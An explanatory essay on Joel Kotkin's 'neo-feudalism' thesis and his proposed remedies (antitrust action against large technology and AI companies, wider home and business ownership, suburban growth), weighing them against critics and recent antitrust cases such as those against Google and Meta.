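# Joel Kotkin's remedies for concentrated power in technology: antitrust, dispersal and property ownership

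## What problem are Kotkin's remedies meant to solve?

Joel Kotkin is an American writer on cities, demography and class who directs the Center for Demographics and Policy at Chapman University. He argues that wealth, property and control over information are becoming so concentrated that Western societies are moving back towards feudalism, with the owners of a few technology companies as the new nobility. To counter this, he would use antitrust law (the law against monopolies and anticompetitive mergers), spread the ownership of homes and small businesses, and let growth move out to suburbs and smaller cities.

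Kotkin gives his fullest diagnosis in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020). He uses "neo-feudalism" to mean a modern society with four medieval features: a steep hierarchy, classes that are hard to leave, an orthodoxy that supports the people at the top, and a majority with little chance of improving its position.

### The four classes

Kotkin puts the tech oligarchs, his term for the owners and heads of the dominant technology companies, at the top. Medieval nobles drew their power from land and the right to bear arms. In a passage from the book quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Kotkin writes that the oligarchs draw theirs largely from "natural monopolies" in web-based business, meaning markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. In *Tech Bros Threaten to Make Serfs of Us All*, the columnist James Marriott (2025) also draws the medieval parallel, comparing people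 who sell on Amazon, drive for Uber or make videos for YouTube to people who work on land that somebody else owns.

Alongside the oligarchs, Kotkin describes a clerisy of academics, journalists, officials and experts who shape accepted opinion. He borrows the word from Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who imagined secular intellectuals guiding society as the church's role shrank. In his account, the clerisy shares many of the oligarchs' beliefs, such as those on globalism and the environment, and spreads them to everyone else. Like the medieval clergy, though, it sometimes restrains the rich.

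Everyone else belongs to what the French once called the Third Estate. In the book's first chapter, Kotkin uses "yeomanry" for this whole estate, including the working class, but in a July 2020 interview, Cannon's *Joel Kotkin Q&A on 'The Coming of Neo-Feudalism'*, he used it only for the property-owning middle class. His remedies depend on this narrower meaning. The new serfs are below the yeomanry and have no realistic hope of owning property or entering the middle class. He argues that the yeomanry is shrinking and the number of serfs is growing.

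Kotkin's evidence is mostly about how income and property are distributed. Between 1945 and 1973, the richest 1 percent of Americans received 4.9 percent of the country's income growth. In the following two decades, they received more than half. Adam Wakeling's 2020 review of the book for Quillette cites two more of Kotkin's figures. The hundred largest landowners in the United States increased their holdings from 27 million acres to 40.2 million between 2007 and 2017. Ninety percent of Americans born in the 1940s went on to earn more than their parents, compared with about half of those born in the 1980s.

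Kotkin sees a threat to democracy as well as to living standards, because he thinks property owners ended the first feudalism and that nobody else is likely to end the second. In the book he draws on the sociologist Barrington Moore, whose formula was "No bourgeois, no democracy". An owner with a house or a shop has some standing that does not depend on an employer, a platform or the state. People without property come to rely on transfers, and Kotkin objects that such redistribution leaves power in the same hands or concentrates it further. He also fears how the losers will revolt. In a long excerpt from the book that the magazine WORLD reprinted as *Defending Western democracy*, he complains that the "peasant rebellions" of North America and Europe have no coherent programme and fall back on nativism and nostalgia. Two years later, the summary of his paper for the Claremont Institute, *The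 Looming Extinction of the Working Class* (2022), warned that American democracy will collapse without a healthy working and middle class.

### What AI changes in his account

Kotkin acknowledges in *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God* (June 2026) that the dominant companies grew up well before the current AI systems. AI speeds up what was already happening. He writes that highly profitable companies are cutting staff, such as Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, which laid off nearly half its employees. He adds that recent computer science graduates face high unemployment.

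Digital technology had rewarded professionals, but in an earlier column for The Spectator Kotkin suspected that AI would disrupt them most. By June 2026 he was writing that ChatGPT and Gemini outperform most college graduates at analysis, basic writing and computation. In *When the AI Revolution is Over* (March 2026), he reports that his graduate students worried mainly about jobs in human resources, media and video games. Coders and analysts, who were fairly comfortable in his 2020 class scheme, may therefore fall towards the serf class while skilled tradespeople keep their position. A page introducing a May 2026 interview, *Joel Kotkin Interviewed About Trades & AI*, describes parents giving up on "my son the computer geek" in favour of "my son, the plumber".

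Kotkin has weaker evidence for the scale of the job losses. He cites one payments company and a set of opinion polls, which do not amount to a forecast, and both of these columns use the same 2023 poll, in which about three in five Americans saw AI as a threat to civilisation. Specialists have not settled the question either. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) sets out three views, in which AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones, and accepts that all three could happen together. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects adjustment without mass unemployment.

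Kotkin's warnings about control over people's minds became harsher between 2025 and 2026. *AI and the Future of Society and Economy* (2025), a book chapter he wrote with his Chapman colleague Marshall Toplansky, is much friendlier to AI than his columns. It describes AI as a way for businesses to stop repeating mistakes, and cites a study in which an algorithm read mammograms with 94.5 percent accuracy, against 88.1 percent for radiologists. Kotkin and Toplansky do see a danger in how chatbots answer questions. A chatbot, they explain, predicts what the user is looking for and returns what other people have published, so its answers tend towards "group think", and the business depends on constantly observing what people do. Even so, they treat privacy as largely gone already. In June 2026, Kotkin wrote that people who no longer need to exercise their minds will become less intelligent and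 economically useless except as consumers, and that technology companies will be in a position to change how those people think.

Kotkin also expects the existing technology oligarchs to keep their power as AI grows. In *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (October 2026), an essay for the online magazine spiked, he allows that some AI companies may join the elite, but argues that the oligarchs largely own many of them. When the stock-market bubble bursts, he expects the established companies to survive on their guaranteed income. "The barons still rule," he concludes, quoting in support what he calls a recent line from *MIT Technology Review*, "There is no AI without Big Tech". That article appeared in December 2023, and the industry has changed a lot since. When the conservative political theorist Bradford Littlejohn wrote *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* (2026), he counted three privately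 held companies worth more than a trillion dollars each: OpenAI, Anthropic, and SpaceX with its AI arm xAI. SpaceX fits Kotkin's account, since Elon Musk was already an oligarch, but OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well. Larger companies hold stakes in both, but if OpenAI and Anthropic have become powers in their own right, a remedy aimed only at Google, Amazon and their peers would miss them.

The argument about ownership does not depend on mass unemployment. Even if new jobs replaced all the lost ones, the owners of the AI systems would still have gained influence over everyone else. The Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, who is not a political ally of Kotkin's, fears that AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*.

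In his June 2026 column, Kotkin writes that the problem lies "not so much with technology itself but with the people creating ...". This view explains most of what he does and does not propose. His remedies deal with who owns the companies and how many other people own enough to stand up to them, rather than with safety tests or limits on what AI models may do. He notes with evident sympathy that Americans want some regulation of AI, by twenty to one on his figure, but the column contains no plan for it. His remedies therefore leave out harms that don't depend on who owns the companies. Ten smaller AI companies could put as many analysts out of work as two large ones, and competition might make them do it faster.

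### Objections to the diagnosis

Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2020, complains that Kotkin presents the claim that middle-class incomes stagnated without engaging with Russ Roberts, Michael Strain and others who have challenged it. The dispute is partly about method, since comparing the same income bracket at two dates can give a different answer from following the same people through their lives. Kling also finds many of the footnotes weak because they cite journalists' turns of phrase rather than research.

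The opening chapter partly supports him. Kotkin writes that the richest 0.1 percent of the world's population held 22 percent of its wealth in 2012. About three pages later, he writes that around four hundred people owned half of the world's assets a little over five years before the book came out. These figures can't both be right, since 0.1 percent of the world's population is about seven million people, far more than four hundred. The second figure is probably a garbled version of a familiar comparison between billionaires and the poorer half of humanity.

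If Kling is right about incomes, measures to raise middle-class pay would address a problem that may not exist, and wider ownership would have to be justified on political grounds, as a source of independence. The case for antitrust would change little. Kling is struck by how suddenly Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google consolidated their power, because people like him had expected the internet to help small firms. He finds Kotkin's thesis about the decline of the bourgeoisie "persuasive and disturbing".

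Evgeny Morozov, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, objects to the word feudalism. In New Left Review, he names Kotkin as the idea's most vocal exponent on the right, though he mostly criticizes socialists who have adopted it. A feudal lord took what peasants produced, by force or the threat of it, and had little reason to improve how they produced it. Morozov argues that technology companies, by contrast, invest on a huge scale. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its research spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion that year while employing one in every 153 American workers. People living off a monopoly they already owned would not need to invest like this. He concludes that these companies are capitalist producers, however roughly they treat their rivals. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a later essay in American Affairs,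 reaches the same conclusion and notes that a software engineer who changes employers at will is unlike a peasant bound to the lord's land.

Morozov also objects that talk of feudalism obscures the state's role. It suggests weak governments and sovereignty divided among lords, whereas the American state helped to build Silicon Valley through military spending and remains tied to it. Kotkin partly answered this objection in 2020, when he described an aristocracy "grafted onto a powerful central state". But by October 2026 he was calling the elite technology companies far more powerful than any state except China and comparing Donald Trump to King John at Runnymede.

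Events in 2026 are mixed evidence of the government's power over technology companies. According to Littlejohn, the US Department of War tried to cut Anthropic off from all government business after the company refused to let the department use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, but within months the department had to ask for the company's newest models. A government able to attempt such a ban is stronger than King John, but having to ask for the models suggests that it is not firmly in charge.

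Kotkin wants to recover the liberal capitalism of the decades after 1945, but Morozov argues that ordinary capitalism, with the state's help, produced the large technology companies. If he is right, a market of smaller firms could produce them again, and a remedy would have to address public contracts and security policy as much as antitrust. Littlejohn keeps the feudal label but defines it more tightly, as a system in which large property-holders, rather than public representatives, wield political power over territories or sectors. His remedy, drawn from Theodore Roosevelt's presidency, does not require a larger yeomanry. It would make private power subject to public law, as when railroads were obliged to serve all customers on equal terms.

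### The missing programme

Kling's main complaint is that the book ends "with a whimper, not a bang". He found that its last part, "A Manifesto for the Third Estate", restated the problem without proposing any policies. Littlejohn, in *The Specter of a New Serfdom* (2022), did find proposals but called them "scattered and vague", and thought Kotkin had no better model to offer than the America of the 1960s. Wakeling liked the book but doubted that Kotkin had a solution, and could not see how opportunities would expand without some government programme, such as a subsidy for jobs or small businesses.

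The text supports the critics. The manifesto has three chapters, on the technological challenge, the shape of neo-feudal society and whether anyone can challenge it. In the excerpt in WORLD, which appears to be the last chapter, Kotkin calls for a new politics centred on opportunity for the middle and working classes, and for renewed pride in Western culture with openness to newcomers. He also wants the Third Estate to find the will to resist. He names no law, tax or agency. He comes closer to policy in the first chapter, where he credits postwar governments with helping to spread prosperity by subsidising homeownership, building infrastructure and permitting labour unions, but he does not say how much of this he would repeat.

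His concrete proposals are elsewhere, in reports such as *Beyond Feudalism*, which he wrote with Toplansky on restoring California's middle class, and in columns written over many years for different occasions. Some readers still see a programme in his work. The political theorist Jodi Dean, in an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, reads him as wanting to subsidise and deregulate the industries behind suburban life: construction and real estate, oil and gas, cars, and corporate agriculture. Her criticism raises an awkward point for an opponent of concentrated power, since several of those industries also have very large companies.

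In *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia* (October 2025), Kotkin imagines a future president who strikes a deal with the ten technology and finance companies that control most of the country's business assets, and imposes a universal basic income to head off a revolt. The companies keep the assets. Wakeling fairly replies to this line of argument that living on a basic income is surely better than starving. But Kotkin's complaint was always about dependence as well as poverty, so his own remedies, whether breaking up a company or owning a house in the suburbs, must also be judged by whether they reduce the power of the few or only make everyone else more comfortable.

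## Would he break up the technology companies or regulate them?

Kotkin has never chosen between breaking up the technology companies and regulating them. Since 2018 he has wanted the government to use antitrust law against the largest ones, but he has not said which company to split, how to divide it, or what legal standard to apply. His most specific proposal is a single sentence in *How AI will embolden the tyranny of Big Tech* (2024), which suggests "perhaps turning them into regulated utilities" and restricting their purchases of serious competitors.

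### What he has asked for since 2018

Kotkin first called for antitrust action in a November 2018 column for The Daily Beast, *To Make the Internet Great Again, Trump Must Smash Facebook*. Donald Trump had just said that his administration was looking at antitrust cases against Amazon, Facebook and Google. Kotkin urged him on, though he was not confident that Trump would act. The headline goes further than the column itself, in which Kotkin argues that little except antitrust action can affect monopolists with unlimited funds but never calls for splitting Facebook.

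Kotkin wrote two more columns in 2019. In *The Resistance We Need*, he applauded the Trump administration for starting to investigate the companies and welcomed the pressure from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, who favoured breaking them up. In the later *The Tech Oligarchs Are Going to Destroy Democracy*, he wrote that "only government action of some kind can stop them now". His one example of a hopeful step was the opposition in both parties to Facebook's plan to issue its own currency. Stopping that plan would keep Facebook out of a new business, but it would neither split the company nor regulate its existing businesses.

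In March 2022, Kotkin complained in *The limits of libertarianism* that free marketers opposed any antitrust action against companies with market shares of 80 to 90 percent. Two months later, in the Hoover Institution's *Joel Kotkin On America's Neo-Feudalism* (2022), an interviewer asked him whether the government might break up the technology companies. He answered that he was "not sure what the best approach would be" and joked that the method was beyond his pay grade. He was definite only that regulators should not have let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp.

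In his October 2026 essay for spiked, Kotkin no longer expects much from the president. He describes a "clearly cowed" Trump calling for light-touch supervision of AI, and sees no new Magna Carta coming. The antitrust record is less bleak. In *Is Antitrust Enough?*, a May 2026 review of the legal scholar Tim Wu's book *The Age of Extraction* for The Nation, Michael Eby reported that the Trump administration had so far continued every major case it inherited, while presenting them as a defence of conservative speech. His account shows that a government can be gentle with these companies on AI and still fight them in court.

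### From market share to political power

Kotkin's case for intervention starts with market shares. In a 2018 column, he wrote that Google had nearly 90 percent of search advertising, Facebook had almost 80 percent of mobile social traffic, and Google and Apple together had more than 95 percent of the operating software on mobile devices. He put Amazon's share at over 40 percent of online sales and nearly 40 percent of cloud computing, which are large shares but not monopolies. The column gives Amazon's share of e-book sales as about 75 percent in one paragraph and more than 90 percent in another.

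He argues that the companies protect these shares by buying potential competitors. Facebook bought Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus, and Google at times bought a new venture every week. The purchases also change what founders aim for. Kotkin told the Hoover Institution that when he reported on Silicon Valley in the 1980s, everybody wanted to build a big company, but that start-ups now sometimes exist only to be bought by one of the oligarchs.

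Kotkin argues that a company without serious rivals can ignore its customers. He takes this point from the investor Peter Thiel, who observed that such firms don't have to "worry about competing with anyone". In a competitive market, Kotkin reasons, a platform that removed lawful opinions would lose users to a newcomer, but a near-monopoly can follow its owners' prejudices without losing many users.

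An outage that Kotkin's Daily Beast column cites as a sign of Facebook's dominance also shows that its users could easily go elsewhere. When Facebook went down for 45 minutes in August 2018, direct visits to publishers' websites rose by more than 10 percent and visits to their mobile apps by 20 percent, which shows that Facebook had been diverting readers from publishers. But Chartbeat, the analytics company that supplied the figures, remarked that users took only seconds to break the habit.

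Kotkin ends with the technology companies' influence on news and politics. Nearly two-thirds of readers got at least some of their news through Facebook and Google, which together took over 89 percent of the growth in online advertising in 2017, so new publications struggled to survive. People with technology fortunes were buying old ones. Jeff Bezos bought the Washington Post, Laurene Powell Jobs the Atlantic, and Marc Benioff Time magazine.

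Antitrust law fits Kotkin's complaints about market share and acquisitions much better than his complaints about influence over elections and newspapers. American law allows a company to be large, but the Sherman Act forbids it to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. For decades judges have mostly looked for harm to consumers through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Neither act makes influence over elections or newspapers an offence, so a court could not act on those complaints even if it agreed with Kotkin about everything.

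Another difficulty is that a break-up can end one company's control of a market without reducing the personal wealth that Kotkin fears will buy up the press. Bezos, not Amazon, owns the Washington Post, and he would still own it if a court split Amazon into five companies. Kotkin often compares the oligarchs to John D. Rockefeller. When the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received stock in each of the new companies, and Rockefeller became richer as those shares rose.

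### Splitting a company or treating it as a utility

In a break-up, a court or regulator makes a company sell part of its business or undo a merger, so that the parts compete. This works when each part can survive by itself, but it works badly in a natural monopoly. A social network may be a natural monopoly, because each new user makes it more useful to all the others. If a court split one into three equal networks, people would tend to gather again on whichever became slightly bigger.

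In *The Resistance We Need*, Kotkin presents a different answer from Michael Lind, whom he calls a centrist. Lind suggests that if the technology companies really are natural monopolies, the government should regulate them as it regulates electricity and water. A utility stays whole, but it must serve all customers on equal terms, usually at prices that a regulator approves. Kotkin reports the idea without endorsing or rejecting it.

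His own language suggests he leans towards Lind's answer. In the other 2019 column he writes, citing a World Bank study, that the companies exploit "natural monopolies", and in 2024 he tentatively favoured the same answer with his "perhaps". He has not described what a regulated Google would look like. Users pay nothing for search, so a price cap would do little for them. The useful rules would cover how Google ranks its own services against other companies', or what it charges advertisers.

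Utility regulation also suits his wider argument less well than he seems to realize. It leaves ownership unchanged and gives new power to officials, who belong to the clerisy he distrusts. Kotkin complains in *The Resistance We Need* that nearly 250 people moved between Google and government in the Obama years. A commission to regulate Google would have to recruit from much the same people, and it would need them for as long as the regulation lasted, whereas a breakup would need officials only until it was complete.

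### What the courts have done

Google's search business is the best test of the remedy, because Kotkin's 2018 figure of nearly 90 percent is close to what a court later found. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, claiming that Google kept its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta agreed in August 2024 and put Google's share of American search queries at about 90 percent.

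The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused to order the sale in his remedy opinion of September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its browser and its Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share part of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default, although in December 2025 Mehta limited such contracts to a year at a time. Google appealed in January 2026.

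The order addresses one cause of Google's 90 percent share. Clicks help a search engine improve its results, so the engine with the most users collects the best data, gives better answers and attracts still more users. Access to some of Google's data would let a rival improve without first matching Google's audience, but the rival would still have to win people away from a default that Google can keep paying for. Even if the order worked so well that rivals doubled their combined share from 10 percent to 20, Google would keep 80 percent, which is within the range Kotkin called monopoly power in 2022. The same shareholders would own the company, and it would be as free as before to decide which news its users see.

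Google lost another case in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally monopolised two markets for the software that places advertisements on websites. This case is closer to Kotkin's worry about publishers, who depend on that software for income. The Justice Department asked for Google to sell its advertising exchange, and Eby still described the sale as a proposal in May 2026.

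The government did worst in the case that best matches Kotkin's views. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which Kotkin says regulators should have stopped. A win could have forced Meta to sell both. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the case, and that by then the company was competing with TikTok and YouTube for people's attention. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling suggests that a merger is much easier to stop than to reverse, which supports Kotkin's 2024 call to restrict such purchases more than it supports his earlier, vaguer calls for action. It does not show that the purchases were harmless when Facebook made them.

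The other two cases have moved more slowly. In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pushing them to use its delivery service. The court set a trial for February 2027. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, claiming that the company degrades rivals' products and makes it hard for iPhone owners to switch to other phones. In June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss that case.

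### Objections from the free market and the left

Thomas Hazlett, an economist at Clemson University, thinks both remedies would do more harm than the companies do. Hazlett (2019) was replying mainly to Lina Khan, the legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, in *The New Trustbusters Are Coming for Big Tech*, a cover story for the libertarian magazine Reason. His argument against utility regulation is that regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee and protect them from newcomers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carriers between 1938 and 1978, and the Federal Communications Commission, which tried to stop the newcomer MCI from competing with AT&T in long-distance calls.

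A technology utility would not have to work like the aviation board, which did its damage largely by deciding who could fly and what they could charge. A rule that Google must treat other businesses equally would not require anyone to get a licence before starting a search engine. Hazlett replies that equal-treatment rules can also protect an incumbent, since AT&T used such rules against MCI. But his account of AT&T ends with an antitrust suit that broke up the company and overcame the regulator's restrictions, so his history is stronger evidence against Lind's option than against a break-up.

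Hazlett bases his case against antitrust itself on prices. He cites Quidsi, a start-up that sold nappies online and that Amazon bought in 2010. Khan treats the purchase as predatory, but Hazlett points out that the founders received $545 million, about $400 million more than investors had put in, and that leading nappy brands were about 18 percent cheaper online in 2019 than before the sale. After selling Quidsi, one founder started another online shop, Jet.com, and sold it to Walmart for $3.3 billion.

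These facts are a stronger objection to Khan's argument than to Kotkin's. If low prices are the test, Amazon passes. But Kotkin's complaint is that founders now build companies to sell to giants, and the founder in this case did so twice. An older tradition judges monopoly by its political effects. Teachout (2026) defends it in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, arguing that Americans must apply their democratic premises to the economy if they are to be free. But somebody then has to decide how much more people should pay for nappies to keep more shops independent, and Kotkin gives no figure. Not all the doubters are libertarians. Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement* is by a writer who long supported stronger antitrust enforcement but thought even then that the big technology companies were a bad target for it.

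Eby argues from the left that antitrust changes too little. Wu wants to break up platforms, keep them out of some lines of business and regulate some like utilities, which is close to what Kotkin suggests in less detail. Eby replies that enforcement comes too late to help the businesses a monopoly has already ruined, and that its gains go to other giants. When the European Union made Google offer Android users a choice of search engines, Google auctioned the places, and small companies such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia largely could not afford them. He expected the likely buyers of Chrome to be OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, and Perplexity, backed by Bezos. Sharing Google's data, he argues, only lets more companies exploit the same users.

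Some of these problems come from how the remedies are designed. Google stopped charging for places on the European choice screen in 2021, so regulators could fix the auction. Blocking a merger also isn't too late if the authorities act before the sale. Eby's criticism about data applies to Kotkin's complaint that companies profile their users, since ten companies with the same data would make that worse. But Kotkin objects even more to a few people deciding what everyone reads, and the criticism doesn't apply there because ten companies would be better than two.

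Eby's argument about the state is stronger. He says Washington finds large platforms useful because a few court orders can reach billions of users' data and a few companies can enforce sanctions within hours. Kotkin noticed something similar in 2022, when former defence and intelligence officials testified that America should not break up its technology companies. He answered that copying China's system of control by a few companies would throw away America's advantages. That answer gives Washington a reason to want smaller companies, but it doesn't show that Washington will want them. Eby's own remedy, public ownership of digital infrastructure, would move control to the government, which Kotkin would hardly consider dispersal.

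### How far antitrust reaches AI

In 2024 Kotkin saw AI as a market dominated by established technology companies. They controlled two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure and could raise the trillions of dollars that AI needed, and he counted only one relative newcomer, the chipmaker Nvidia, among the "AI superpowers". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, likewise attributed the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft in AI to their existing data, computing power and money.

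The newcomers have since become giants themselves. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares on the stock market, and describes the company's business as highly dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also discusses a book by Cecilia Rikap, who argues that these three "cloud giants" dominate a circle of smaller companies without owning them. So Kotkin was wrong about who would build the leading AI companies, though he may still be right about who profits from them and who could cut off their computing power.

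Antitrust law can address this kind of dependence, though less easily than a merger. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of part of a company as well as the whole. In a January 2025 report on the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, FTC staff described deals that gave the investors revenue-sharing rights and some say in decisions, and committed the AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investors' own cloud services. A regulator could ban exclusive terms, or make cloud companies offer computing power to all AI developers equally. Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes would be harder. In the search case, the Justice Department initially sought to make Google give up its AI investments, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

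A monopoly case against the AI developers would be even harder, since Kotkin's argument starts from market shares of 80 or 90 percent and several companies are competing to build the best models. That competition has already protected Google, because Mehta cited the arrival of AI chatbots, which people were starting to use in place of search, as a reason for caution in his remedy against the company.

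### The exception he makes for SpaceX

Kotkin is much kinder to SpaceX than to the other large technology companies. In a May column (UnHerd, 2026), he welcomed its coming share sale as "an opportunity to propel humanity toward a greater future" and as evidence that investors were turning from digital platforms to physical industry. The column does not mention concentration, or that SpaceX had already merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. On Kotkin's website, *The Economy* (2026) lists the column three days before his attack on "tech oligarchs playing God".

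The sale raised nearly $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, City Journal reported. Much of that value depended on expectations for AI. The lead bank expected the AI business's revenue to grow from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!, which cited the Financial Times. Investors who believed that forecast were buying a chatbot company at least as much as a rocket company, so the sale is poor evidence for the shift Kotkin describes.

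He has a case for treating SpaceX differently from companies that buy their competitors, because it produces new ones. It took business from Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which he considers lazy after decades with little competition, and his 2025 New Geography article, *Inside America's Right-Wing Tech Armoury*, counts around 40 new firms as its spin-offs. Kotkin and Toplansky (2022) also accepted that private space companies would need "some form of regulation".

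But Kotkin made the same defence of Google and Amazon when they were younger, and decided that it no longer held once they were dominant. In 2022 he told the Hoover Institution that the tech oligarchs would dominate space too, "because nobody else has the money". Musk now controls the leading American launch company, a large AI developer and the social network X. Kotkin would readily recognise this as concentrated power if Google owned the same three businesses.

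## How would wider ownership and suburban growth spread power?

Kotkin wants far more people to own homes and small businesses, because he expects owners to stand up to the state and the tech oligarchs. Building on cheaper land would probably let more families buy homes. But it would do little to change who controls the technology companies, and homeowners often use their political influence to stop new building near them.

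### The argument from property

Kotkin makes the political argument most directly in a newspaper column, *Property and Democracy in America* (2019). Homes make up about two-thirds of the wealth of middle-income Americans, so a house is their main source of the independence he sees in property. It also gives them a stake in how officials run the town. Owners, he writes, are "far more engaged with their communities" than people who rent or only earn wages. If ownership declines, he expects voters to stop protecting property they do not have, and parties to compete over "who can give the most away to the modern-day peasantry". In 2022 he argued similarly that nobody can expect lifelong renters to believe in laissez-faire.

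The column cites no study to support the claim about engagement. It also says the median owner has more than 40 times the net worth of the median renter, but two months earlier, in *In Defense of Houses* (2019), Kotkin had put the ratio at more than 85. Neither figure shows how much buying a house adds to a family's wealth, because older and richer people are more likely to buy in the first place.

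Kotkin cites Aristotle, Jefferson and Madison in support of wider property ownership. Aristotle does support him, arguing in the *Politics* that citizens with moderate property govern best because the very rich will not obey and the very poor know only how to submit. But in *Own Nothing and Love It* (2022), an essay with the demographer Wendell Cox, Kotkin explains Aristotle's word *oligarchia* as "an unelected power elite". Aristotle meant rule by the wealthy, and he thought that elections favoured it.

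In a 1785 letter to Madison, Jefferson called small landholders "the most precious part of a state" and proposed dividing inheritances among all the children and taxing large properties at steeply progressive rates. Kotkin recommends neither measure in his housing essays. Jefferson's ideal owner was also a farmer who could live off his land, whereas most suburban owners live on wages and have a mortgage.

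Madison had almost the same fear as Kotkin. He told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that a future majority without property would either threaten other people's property or become the tools of the rich. He was arguing that landowners were the safest people to trust with the vote. Kotkin's answer to the same worry is more democratic, because he wants to make more people owners.

### What he would change

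Kotkin and Toplansky made their proposals for California in *Beyond Feudalism* (2020). *California Nightmarin’*, an approving summary by the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, lists three: rethink climate policies that raise costs for workers, reform education and make housing affordable again. In an accompanying column, *Is the California Dream Finished?* (2020), Kotkin and Toplansky add looser business rules, more room for remote work, and a state-led push for jobs and homes in cheaper inland regions. They suggest incentives to bring a Tesla plant to Fresno or a Google support office to Manteca, which would send public money to two of the companies whose power worries Kotkin. An earlier Chapman report, summarised in RealClearPublicAffairs' *California Feudalism* (2020), also called for roads, dams and power lines. Neither summary explains what education reform would change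 in schools.

Cox and Kotkin (2023), in *Housing Report*, offer a much more specific plan. They would make most of inland California a "Housing Opportunity Area", exempt from state rules that limit urban growth and from parts of the California Environmental Quality Act, which opponents can use to delay projects. Developers would get almost automatic approval for projects above a minimum size, such as 50 homes, even far from existing towns. Cox and Kotkin count 40,000 square miles of dry farming and grazing land that could take new homes with little fire risk. In existing cities, they favour reusing empty offices and shops, and accept that some neighbourhoods could gradually add small second units.

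This plan would take power from local governments, something Kotkin criticizes the YIMBY movement for doing. State legislators would override inland counties instead of coastal cities. The 50-home threshold also suits large builders better than small ones. An Orange County property developer helped fund the report, and developers would gain from its plan, though that does not make the plan wrong.

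Kotkin offers nothing this detailed for small businesses. He told The Times in *Dark Days Lie Ahead in the Dystopia of California* (2019) that their owners "are systematically being wiped out", but his remedy is mostly lighter regulation. *How to Save Our Urban Centers* (2025) comes closest to a working example, praising Bellflower and Paramount, two small cities near Los Angeles, for doing the basics well. Bellflower encouraged new businesses, from upholsterers to a comedy club. Most cities in the area remove graffiti within 24 hours of a report, which helps shops attract customers but does not help them compete with Amazon.

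### What price does to a buyer

Cox and Kotkin measure affordability by dividing the median house price by the median household income before tax. They call a market affordable if the result is 3 or less, and severely unaffordable if it is above 5.

A household that earns $80,000 a year and saves 10 percent of it sets aside $8,000 a year. If a house costs three times the household's income, or $240,000, a 20 percent deposit is $48,000 and takes six years to save. If the house costs nine times the household's income, or $720,000, the deposit is $144,000 and takes 18 years. With a 30-year loan at 7 percent interest, repayments would take about 19 percent of the household's income for the cheaper house and 57 percent for the more expensive one, a share few lenders would allow.

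Cox and Kotkin cite a study in which the median family in San Francisco would need 125 years to save a deposit, compared with 12 in Houston. That time depends as much on the family's saving rate as on the price of the house. If a San Francisco house costs ten times the family's income, 125 years implies that the family saves less than 2 percent of its income each year. High rents may well explain such a low rate.

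Cheaper land alone does not bring home prices down to three times income. Cox and Kotkin present Ontario Ranch, east of Los Angeles, as a model of suburban growth, but prices there started in the mid-$500,000s in 2023. That is nearly seven times the income of the household in the example, which would need about 14 years to save the deposit.

### Growth limits and density

Good evidence supports Kotkin's claim that limits on outward growth make land more expensive. Arthur Grimes and Yun Liang (2009) compared land on either side of Auckland's urban boundary, allowing for other influences on its price. A hectare just inside was worth about ten times as much as a hectare just outside. Cox and Kotkin cite the planner Peter Hall, who estimated in the early 1970s that planning permission in Britain multiplied the value of land by five to ten. We cannot tell from these ratios how far house prices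 would fall without the limits, because a boundary lowers the value of land outside it as well as raising the value of land inside.

Kotkin's comparisons between whole cities are weaker. In *The Road to Neo-Feudalism* (2024), he reports that no market without growth limits was severely unaffordable in 2019. But cities with strict limits also often have little flat land. The economist Albert Saiz (2010) used satellite and elevation data to estimate that water and steep slopes rule out building on about 73 percent of the land within 50 kilometres of central San Francisco, compared with about 8 percent around Houston. Kotkin also cites a White House report that found excessive regulation had raised house prices by 100 percent in Los Angeles and 150 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area. That estimate covers housing regulation in general, so it supports the case for legalising apartments as much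 as it supports Kotkin's.

Kotkin's argument that densification raises prices is weaker. Dense cities are expensive, as he says, but expensive land is a reason to build densely. Studies of what happens after new construction mostly contradict him. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed compared rents near new apartment buildings in low-income areas of American cities with rents slightly farther away and near sites that developers built on later. The new buildings lowered nearby rents by about 6 percent.

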